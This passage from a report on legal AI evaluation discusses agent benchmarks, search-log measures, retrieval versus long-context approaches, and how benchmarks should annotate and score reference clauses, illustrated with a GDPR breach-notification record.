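The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. Without tools and with only one attempt, it passed 8.7%. The average drop across all models was 22.5 percentage points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models could no longer work in several steps, but the test clearly depends on search, unlike LegalBench.

More searching did not mean better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5%. Drozdov and colleagues also examined the logs for a question about a Virginia company that had leased faulty refrigerated trailers:

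| Model | Tool calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | Cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 174 | Met every criterion but cited no authority |
| Grok 4.3 | Not stated | Never searched CourtListener, cited three authorities and earned 76% of the marks |

All three failed the question, but their developers would need to fix different things.

Newer models do better. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an online ranking updated on November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 55.77% and three models are tied for second with 55.29%. These scores correspond to 116 and 115 correct answers on the 208-question test set.

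Two other projects from 2026 test agents on Chinese law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, a small agent that can search both the web and a local collection of statutes. It averaged 55.90 across seven tasks, against 39.19 for the best rival research agent. Its lead was largest in reciting statutes, which models relying on memory or web search reproduced less accurately. These scores are also based on the agents' answers, though reciting a statute depends heavily on finding the right text.

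*LexAgentHallu* (2026) tests legal agents for hallucinations, but its instructions partly determine when an agent stops searching. The agent must not repeat an identical search, and it must answer after one good web result. These rules save money, but they make it hard to tell whether the agent would have stopped too early without them.

### What a log of searches can show

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, points out that a score for the final answer does not show how often an agent searched, when it stopped or which steps were necessary. Drozdov and colleagues score only the answer because agents can reach it by different routes. But a tester can still check whether an agent opened the necessary passages, whatever route it took.

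The following log is invented. A lawyer asks whether Alder Foods can end its supply agreement with Brant Logistics if Brant's owner transfers Brant to another of the owner's subsidiaries. Section 14.2 lets Alder end the agreement after a "Change of Control". Section 1.1 defines that term to exclude transfers within the same corporate group, so the correct answer is no. Both sections are reference clauses.

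| Step | What the agent did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for "end supply agreement if Brant is sold" | Five chunks from other companies' contracts |
| 2 | Searched for "Brant Logistics change of control" | The table of contents of the right agreement |
| 3 | Opened section 14 | Section 14.2 |
| 4 | Repeated the search from step 2 | The same table of contents |
| 5 | Answered "Yes, under section 14.2" | |

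With both clauses marked, a program can calculate most of what a developer needs to know:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reference clauses opened | 1 of 2 |
| Searches before opening the first one | 2 |
| Opened reference clauses cited in the answer | 1 of 1 |
| Repeated searches | 1 of 3 |
| Stopped before opening every reference clause | Yes |

An answer score would record only that the agent was wrong. Someone checking the citation might approve it, because section 14.2 appears to support the answer. The log shows that the agent never looked up the defined term, so its developer could instruct it to check definitions before answering. The log doesn't show whether another search would have found section 1.1, but the developer can test this by letting the agent continue searching.

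In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used similar measures on 830 questions outside law. Six agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, where annotators had marked the relevant ones. Liu and colleagues classified a wrong answer as a "retrieval gap" if the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question, and as a "utilization gap" if it did.

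Retrieval gaps caused 52–64% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Across the six agents, accuracy rose almost exactly in line with the share of relevant documents found. Six agents are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern also held when agents were compared on the same question. Agents that found a document sufficient to answer it usually answered correctly, while agents that missed it almost never did.

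Unsuccessful runs usually kept searching without finding the missing evidence, rather than stopping too early. They lasted much longer than successful runs, which generally found their evidence early and ended soon afterwards. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, had a median of 33. An automatic judge could easily confuse stopping too early with searching too long. The scoring instructions in *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026), for instance, give both premature answers and needless searching the lowest mark for stopping.

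Liu and colleagues' classification would need two changes for legal work. It treats one sufficient document as enough, but legal questions often depend on several passages. In the invented log, finding section 14.2 could make the error look like a utilization gap, even though the agent never found the definition. The classification also counts whole documents, while the search tool displays at most 512 tokens of each result. An agent could therefore be credited with finding a long contract without seeing the relevant clause.

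An agent can also open a document without reading it. In Legal Research Bench, agents can store a long court decision and use another tool to ask questions about it. To show what the agent read, the log has to record the passages that tool returned as well as the decision the agent stored.

### Can a long context window replace retrieval?

If the whole corpus fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, a builder can leave out the retriever and give the model everything. Pipitone and Houir Alami object to this for the same reasons they prefer short search results, and because long inputs take longer to process.

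Length is no longer a serious obstacle to giving a model a whole contract. The average merger agreement in LegalBench-RAG has 351,476 characters, or about 88,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. By 2025, several companies offered models with context windows of a million tokens, enough for 11 such agreements. The whole corpus is about 20 million tokens, so even a 10-million-token window would hold only half of it. Lawyers searching a large collection therefore still need a retriever, though they may not if they already know which contract to read.

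*Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on six documents, mainly fund, loan and share purchase agreements. One system gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 all six documents, about 163,000 tokens, with every question. The other used an embedding model and a reranker to select ten sections, and processed about 9,400 tokens per question. Another Claude model compared both answers with a reference answer.

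The judge rated the answers equally good on 16 of 18 questions and preferred the full-text system on the other two. Both depended on several clauses that refer to one another. Hany and colleagues suspect that the search missed some of the clauses, but they could not confirm this because they had not marked the right sections. They also tested a system in which the model reads an index of section summaries and cross-references, then chooses what to open. That system tied with the full-text one on all 18 questions and cost 25% less.

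This is encouraging for retrieval, but the test was small. With two losses in 18 questions, the true loss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 35%. A tie can mean both answers were equally wrong. The researchers work for Syntheia, which sells document indexing for legal AI, and its engineers drafted the questions with the help of a Claude model.

Whether it is cheaper to retrieve passages or reread the full text depends on the size of the collection. AI providers charge less when a model rereads text that they have recently stored, a practice called caching. Hany and colleagues calculate that, with this discount, rereading the full text is cheaper only if the collection is less than about ten times as long as the retrieved passages. For 9,400 retrieved tokens, the limit is about 94,000 tokens, slightly more than one average merger agreement.

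Agents complicate this calculation because they search and read repeatedly. Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 5.36 million tokens per question on Legal Research Bench, about 33 times as many as the full-text system used for six contracts. The comparison does not show which method is more efficient, because Gemini had to search US law rather than six known documents. But letting an agent search a small set of contracts could easily use more tokens than giving the model all of them.

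## What linking each question to its reference clause requires

Someone has to mark the right passage for each question before anyone can calculate recall or check whether an agent opened the right section. LegalBench-RAG avoided that work by reusing the marked passages in four older datasets, which differ in who marked the text and how much of it they marked.

| Dataset | Who marked the text | Unit | Review | Agreement |
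|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | Law students | Any stretch of text | Three more annotators, with attorneys involved | Not reported |
| ContractNLI | A researcher and two crowd workers | Sentence or list item | The researcher corrected the merged marks | Not reported |
| MAUD | Teams of three law students | One or more stretches of text | A merger lawyer checked every annotation | Lawyers recall agreeing with about 80% |
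| PrivacyQA | Seven people with legal training | Sentence | At least three experts marked each test question | Some overlap on 74 of 100 questions |

CUAD's procedure was the most thorough. Law students trained for 70–100 hours and followed over 100 pages of rules (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). They labelled each contract, then ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed, and attorneys reviewed the results. Contract-review software then flagged unlabelled clauses as relevant. Attorneys and students added the correct ones and repeated this step until nearly all the remaining suggestions were wrong.

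ContractNLI needed far fewer people. Annotators decided whether each of 607 NDAs supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 fixed statements, such as that the recipient may share information with employees. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) reports that two crowd workers marked passages in most of the documents and were told to put coverage first. A researcher then merged and corrected their marks. For most of the test set, the researcher also read the whole contract to find passages the workers had missed. For the training set, the researcher reviewed only what the workers had marked, so it is more likely to have relevant passages left unmarked.

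LegalBench-RAG's average score gives equal weight to all four datasets, so it combines four different standards for what counts as relevant.

### What the $2 million for CUAD pays for

Hendrycks and colleagues value CUAD at over $2 million and call this conservative. They assume that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, that each review took 5 to 10 minutes, and that an hour is worth $500:

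$$9{,}283 \times 4 \times \text{5 to 10 minutes} = 3{,}094 \text{ to } 6{,}189 \text{ hours}$$

At $500 an hour, this comes to $1.5–3.1 million. An estimate of $2 million is fair but not conservative, because the same assumptions allow a figure as low as $1.5 million.

The figure is also an estimate of the work's value, not the amount paid. It applies the rate of a lawyer in a large US firm to all the work, although students did much of it. ContractNLI's crowd workers earned $18.31 an hour on average. At that wage, the same hours would cost about $57,000 to $113,000, though crowd workers could not necessarily do the job. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) values its dataset of 152 merger agreements at $5 million by multiplying the same $500 hourly rate by more than 10,000 hours. However, some of those hours came from machine-learning researchers, and the annotators were unpaid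 volunteers.

Annotation takes many hours, whatever the wage, because an annotator has to read the whole contract to establish that a clause is missing. CUAD has 510 contracts and 41 categories, so it records 20,910 decisions about whether a contract contains a type of clause. At the $500 rate, each decision cost $74–148. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) makes a similar count for ContractNLI, whose training set has 7,191 answers and 559,215 decisions about whether a passage is evidence, or about 78 per answer. Annotators marked only the relevant passages, so most of these "decisions" are passages that somebody presumably read and left unmarked.

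Questions can be cheap to collect, but finding the text that answers them is expensive. PrivacyQA paid crowd workers $2 for every five questions about a phone app's privacy, which comes to $700 for all 1,750.

### Choosing the unit

Letting annotators mark any stretch of text is the most exact method, but they will draw the boundaries differently. *LexGLUE* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, explains that the benchmark leaves out CUAD partly because some of CUAD's categories mix short and long answers. In the category for a contract's parties, for example, some labels contain only a company's name, while others contain a whole phrase explaining what the contract will call the companies.

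Such differences affect scores. CUAD counts a system's answer as a match if the distinct words it shares with the marked clause make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two combined. Suppose annotators mark a clause with 40 distinct words, and a system highlights the full paragraph around it, which has 100. The overlap is 40%, so the system gets no credit, even though a lawyer reading its answer would see the whole clause.

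ContractNLI and PrivacyQA avoid this problem by dividing the text into sentences in advance. Koreeda and Manning prefer whole sentences because they give a lawyer enough context to understand and check the evidence. This loses some precision when only half of a long sentence matters.

Marking whole documents is the least exact option. The annotators Zhao and colleagues hired for their Canadian benchmark copied out the passages they relied on, but the published retrieval scores are based on whole documents. The decisions are long, so a system can earn full credit for finding one even if the part it returns is irrelevant to the question.

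Whatever the unit, the record should store its position in the original text and not the number of a chunk. The Pfizer clause on exclusive negotiations runs from character 51,520 to character 52,804. If a system cuts the file into equal chunks without overlap and numbers them from zero, the clause falls into different chunks depending on the chunk size:

| Chunk size | Chunks that contain the clause |
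|---|---|
| 500 characters | 103, 104 and 105 |
| 1,024 characters | 50 and 51 |
| 8,192 characters | 6 |

A benchmark that recorded a clause's location as "chunks 103 to 105" would work only for systems that split documents into 500-character chunks. If the benchmark records character positions, a program can find the chunks that contain the clause in any system, including one that splits documents at section boundaries.

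Positions shift if the file changes. Koreeda and Manning removed line breaks, headers and footers from their contracts, and anyone who extracted the text again with different software would get different positions. A careful benchmark builder therefore publishes the exact text file and stores each clause's wording next to its position, so a program can find the clause again. For statutes, section and paragraph numbers are a useful third identifier.

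The record for each question has to hold a list of text positions, because one start and one end are often not enough. Wang and colleagues report that the text relevant to a single point in a merger agreement is often in several pieces, separated by anything from a sentence to several pages. In ContractNLI, 28% of the answers that have evidence rely on separate passages.

### The shortest clause or everything needed

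Koreeda and Manning required the evidence to be as short as possible but still make sense alone. In the Evelozcity agreement, the annotators therefore marked the words that introduce the exception as well as the exception itself.

Definitions are harder to handle. In one of Koreeda and Manning's examples, an NDA lets the recipient share information only with its "Representatives". Whether outside advisers count depends on the definition of that term, which may be on another page. An annotator who marks only the permission has left out the definition needed to answer the question. The invented Alder Foods agreement had the same problem with "Change of Control".

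An exception elsewhere in the contract can also reverse an answer. In their development set, Koreeda and Manning found an exception in a separate passage for 7% of the answers with evidence, and 44% of the contracts had at least one such case. If a benchmark labels only the main rule, a search that misses the exception would still get full marks, and the generator would then state the opposite of what the contract provides.

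Annotators can also mark too much. Almost every clause in a contract uses defined terms, and if annotators marked every definition, a search would score lower on recall for failing to return the meaning of "Agreement". A workable rule is to mark a definition or exception only if the answer could change without it. Annotators can then label each passage's role, such as main rule, definition or exception, so that a developer can see which kind the search tends to miss.

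### One source or all of them

Koreeda and Manning marked all the evidence, even when it was redundant. If an NDA states twice that employees may see the information, both sentences are marked, and a search that returns only one of them gets 50% recall. This scoring is correct for a lawyer who needs a list of every termination right in a contract, but it is too low for someone who only wants to know whether employees may see the information, because one sentence is enough to answer that.

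A plain list of passages cannot express this difference. The record has to show which passages belong together and which can replace each other. One way is to list every set of passages that would be enough, and score the search on the set that it came closest to completing:

$$\text{recall} = \max_j \frac{|S_j \cap R|}{|S_j|}$$

*S_j* is one sufficient set and *R* is what the search returned. Suppose two appeal court decisions each state the rule, and answering the question requires either decision plus the same statute. The sufficient sets are {decision A, statute} and {decision B, statute}. The formula gives 100% to a search that returns decision B and the statute, and 50% to a search that returns both decisions but not the statute. Scoring against a plain list of all three documents would give both searches 67%.

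The alternatives must have equal authority. A trial court's summary of the rule may have the same wording as the appeal court's, but a lawyer would prefer to cite the higher court. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored the rank of the court and the age of the decision in their evaluation.

A question can also be linked to too many statutes. When Zheng and colleagues split up their multiple-choice questions on housing law, they took the statutes for each new question from the original question's citations. A statute that supported only the first option may therefore count as a correct retrieval result for questions about the other options.

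### Questions with no answer, and answers with a date

People often ask questions that the documents do not answer. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write PrivacyQA's questions without seeing the policies, and 573 of the 1,750 questions were unanswerable. Their legal experts looked for the reasons and found that about 4% of these questions made no sense. Of the rest, half were about something a privacy policy could cover, a third were about privacy but not the policy (such as whether the company had ever had a breach), and the others were about unrelated matters, such as how much space the app takes up.

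Only some of these are good test items. If vague questions are also removed, about 180 of the 573 are clear questions that a privacy policy would normally answer but the given policy does not. For these, a useful system would report that the policy doesn't address the question. If a user asks about storage space, it would be better to reply that a privacy policy is the wrong place to look. The record should therefore include the reason the answer is missing.

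Unanswerable questions also need a separate score. If no passage is marked, recall is zero divided by zero. PrivacyQA treats an empty result as correct for these questions, so a program that returned nothing for every question had an average F1 of 28%, higher than the 19% to 20% scored by three keyword searches that did return sentences.

Annotators can confirm that a contract doesn't contain an answer by reading all of it. They can't do this for a collection of case law, so they can accurately record only that they found no answer.

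References to statutes and cases also need a jurisdiction and a date. Zheng and colleagues used state statutes from 2021, or the most recently published set where 2021 was unavailable, so the corpus may mix years. Mixing years does little harm if the record names the version, because a tester can then tell a wrong answer from one that is right under newer law. Existing tests rarely examine the effect of date or jurisdiction. Only three of the 317 questions Das and colleagues wrote depend specifically on either.

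### When annotators disagree

PrivacyQA's figure of 74% agreement is generous. Ravichander and colleagues counted experts as disagreeing only if the sentences they had marked did not overlap at all. The remaining 26 questions in the sample had various causes:

| Reason for disagreement | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | 11 |
| Different evidence for whether the company does something | 4 |
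| Different readings of the policy | 3 |
| A partial answer that only some experts marked | 2 |
| Other, including personal views | 6 |

The most common cause was an ambiguous question. When a user asks who can contact them through an app, they may be asking about other users, the company or advertisers. Rewriting the question might resolve this, but better legal training would not.

A stricter comparison scores each expert's sentences against those of the other experts, and it gave an average F1 of 69%. A retriever that scored 69% would perform about as well as a person with legal training, and a much higher score might mean only that it had learned one group's habits. The LegalBench-RAG results described earlier include no human score like this for comparison.

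Builders then have to combine the experts' marks. Suppose one expert marks sentences 4 and 5, a second marks only 5, and a third marks 5 and 9. If a sentence counts as relevant when any expert marked it, the right answer is 4, 5 and 9, and a search that returns only sentence 5 has a recall of 33%. If a majority has to agree, only sentence 5 counts, and the same search has a recall of 100%. *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021), which reuses PrivacyQA, follows the first rule. Either rule is acceptable, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

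Publishing every annotator's marks is safest. MAUD recorded only what each student team had agreed on, so agreement between annotators could not be calculated later. It does report a useful check, in which an outside attorney answered questions about ten contracts and disagreed with only three of 440 labels. After talking to the annotation team, the attorney accepted the original label in all three cases. But the check covered multiple-choice answers, not whether the students had marked the right text. The lawyers' estimate of 80% covers the students' annotations more generally, and suggests that about one in five needed a second look.

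### Machine drafts and expert checks

Language models can reduce the cost of annotation, but starting from a passage and writing a question about it can leave the question's links incomplete. Das and colleagues had a model write questions and answers from the text of a law, and a legal expert then reviewed them all. The first link takes little extra work, because the builder knows which passage the question came from. However, it shows only that this passage contains an answer. Another article may contain it too, and writing questions this way doesn't require the model to check.

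According to the dataset description, the expert reviewing the claims that software had extracted from answers rejected 130 of the 968.

Zhao and colleagues began with the search instead. Legal experts had advised them that finding the cases is the hardest step, so they left it to people. Annotators searched CanLII (a free Canadian legal database) and Westlaw, chose the cases and copied the relevant passages. Only then did Gemini 2.5 Pro draft an answer for them to check and edit. Once it had done so, the software locked the list of cases, so that annotators could not adjust their research to fit the draft. This is the better design for a test of retrieval, because a model's mistakes can affect the wording of the answer but not the choice of sources. (Those databases may use some AI in their own search functions, as Zhao and colleagues note.)

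The project cost about 6,000 Canadian dollars, including the evaluation by experts, or about 11 dollars for each of the 532 questions. Students earned 20 dollars an hour and the paralegal 40, according to the paper's ethics statement. Low wages explain part of the difference in cost from CUAD, and the rest comes mainly from how much the annotators had to read. CUAD's annotators read every page, whereas Zhao and colleagues' annotators stopped when they had enough cases to answer the question.

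### The passages nobody marked

Recall, precision and nDCG all treat an unmarked passage as irrelevant, which assumes that annotators marked every relevant one. Annotators for the Canadian benchmark were instead instructed to use no more than ten sources per question, pick the best ones and avoid very long documents if possible. Zhao and colleagues later lifted the limit but still asked for fewer than ten on average. The resulting list of cases is good for writing an answer, but nobody intended it to include every relevant case.

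The corpus makes missing labels more likely. Of its 1,117 documents, 588 are included because an expert marked them for at least one question. Many of the questions are variations on the same facts, so a decision marked for one question may well help with another without being marked for it. Ruling this out would take almost 600,000 judgments, one for each document and question pair.

When Zhao and colleagues expanded the lists for 30 questions after the experts' review, nDCG rose while recall fell for most of the systems. The same new judgments can cause both changes.

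Suppose the original list for a question has four decisions, and a system returns two of them, in third and seventh place. The experts then approve eight more decisions. The same system had returned three of these, in first, second and fifth place, and the other systems had returned the remaining five.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions found in the first ten results | 2 of 4 | 5 of 12 |
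| Recall@10 | 50% | 42% |
| Precision@10 | 20% | 50% |
| nDCG@10 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Recall rises only if the system found a larger share of the new decisions than of the old ones. Here it found half of the old ones but only three of the eight new ones, so recall falls. With 12 relevant decisions, recall@10 also cannot exceed 83%, because ten results can include at most ten of them.

nDCG compares the ranking with the best possible first ten results, so after the tenth relevant decision, further ones no longer make the target harder. It also gives the most credit to the top places. The system's first two results had counted as errors, and correcting them added 1.63 to a total that had been only 0.83.

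The order of the four systems barely changed, probably because all four had been losing credit for similar reasons. The pairs that swapped places had started only about one point apart, so an incomplete list may not separate two nearly equal retrievers. The best system's recall of 46% does not necessarily mean that it misses more than half of the useful cases.

Zhao and colleagues define the completeness assumption slightly differently, as the idea that a correct answer must be based on all the relevant documents. This is a separate problem from an incomplete list, because even with a perfect list, a system may need only two of the twelve decisions to answer well. Judging more documents fixes an incomplete list, but only sufficient sets, or a similar rule, can avoid requiring a system to find more than the question needs.

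### Pooling

The method that Zhao and colleagues used on the 30 questions is a form of pooling, which search researchers have long used when a collection is too large to read. It works as follows:

1. Several different systems search for the same question.
2. The builder combines their top results, for example the first ten from each, and removes duplicates.
3. Annotators judge every document in the pool, ideally without knowing which system returned it or how highly it ranked.
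4. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, or as unjudged.

Four systems with ten results each produce at most 40 documents per question, so the annotators would read under 4% of the Canadian corpus for each one. CUAD's software check was similar, in that people judged what the software had found and added anything they had missed.

A pool contains only the documents that its contributing systems retrieved. The four systems in the Canadian test all used embedding models, three shared the same reranker, and none was a pure keyword search. A relevant decision that only BM25 would have found still counts as an error. A new system with a different approach would be at a similar disadvantage, because the annotators never judged the unusual decisions it found.

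Builders can estimate how serious this is by removing the relevant documents that only one system contributed, then scoring that system again as if it were new. If its score drops sharply, the benchmark will be unfair to future systems. Builders can also report how many of a new system's top results nobody has judged. If seven out of ten are unjudged, a low score is weak evidence that the system retrieves poorly.

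Pooling is also slow. Zhao and colleagues' experts took more than an hour per question on average to check the results of three search methods, while the original research and writing took 15 to 23 minutes. The original work was faster partly because annotators could copy a case from one question to its variations. At 20 Canadian dollars an hour, checking all 532 questions would cost over 10,600 dollars, more than the whole project cost. A cheaper plan is to pool a random sample of questions, as Zhao and colleagues did, and use it to estimate how incomplete the other lists are.

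### A complete record for one question

This example applies these decisions to a common GDPR question: how soon must a company report a data breach to the regulator?

The word "company" is ambiguous because under the GDPR it could mean a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. The 72-hour deadline applies to controllers, while Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller without undue delay. Unclear questions were the main cause of disagreement in PrivacyQA, so the first step in the record is to clarify the question's wording.

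| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How soon must a company that controls personal data report a breach to the regulator under the GDPR? |
| Answer | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| Jurisdiction | European Union |
| Version | Regulation (EU) 2016/679, English text, as it applied from May 25, 2018 |
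| Main rule | Article 33(1), first sentence |
| Definition | Article 4(12), "personal data breach" |
| Parallel wording | Recital 85 |
| Sufficient set | Article 33(1) |
| Related, but not an answer | Article 34, on telling the people affected |

Article 33(1) is enough for this question because it contains the deadline, the point from which it runs, and the exception. Its second sentence requires a company that reports late to give reasons, so that sentence would matter for a question about missing the deadline.

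Article 4(12) defines a breach to include accidental destruction or loss of data as well as leaks. A reader can answer the general question without this definition. If the question described a company that had accidentally deleted its customer records, the reader would need the definition, because they might not realise that the deletion counts as a breach. The sufficient set would then be Articles 33(1) and 4(12).

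Recital 85 repeats the 72-hour deadline in almost the same words. Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create obligations, so the recital supports the right answer but is not an equal alternative to the article. If the record were a plain list of three passages, a search that returned only the recital would score 33%, and so would one that returned only Article 33(1). With the sufficient set, the recital search scores 0% and the Article 33(1) search scores 100%. A developer can still see from the roles that the recital search found the right topic.

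The record would also store each passage's wording and its position in a fixed copy of the regulation. Article numbers would be enough for a lawyer, but a program needs the positions to check whether a chunk that starts in the middle of Article 33 includes the deadline.

The version field matters because the deadline may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Before using this record to test answers about current law, an annotator has to check whether the EU has adopted the change and from what date it applies. If it has, the annotator should keep the old record, give it an end date, and add a new record for the amended text. Without the new record, the benchmark would mark a system wrong for finding the current law.
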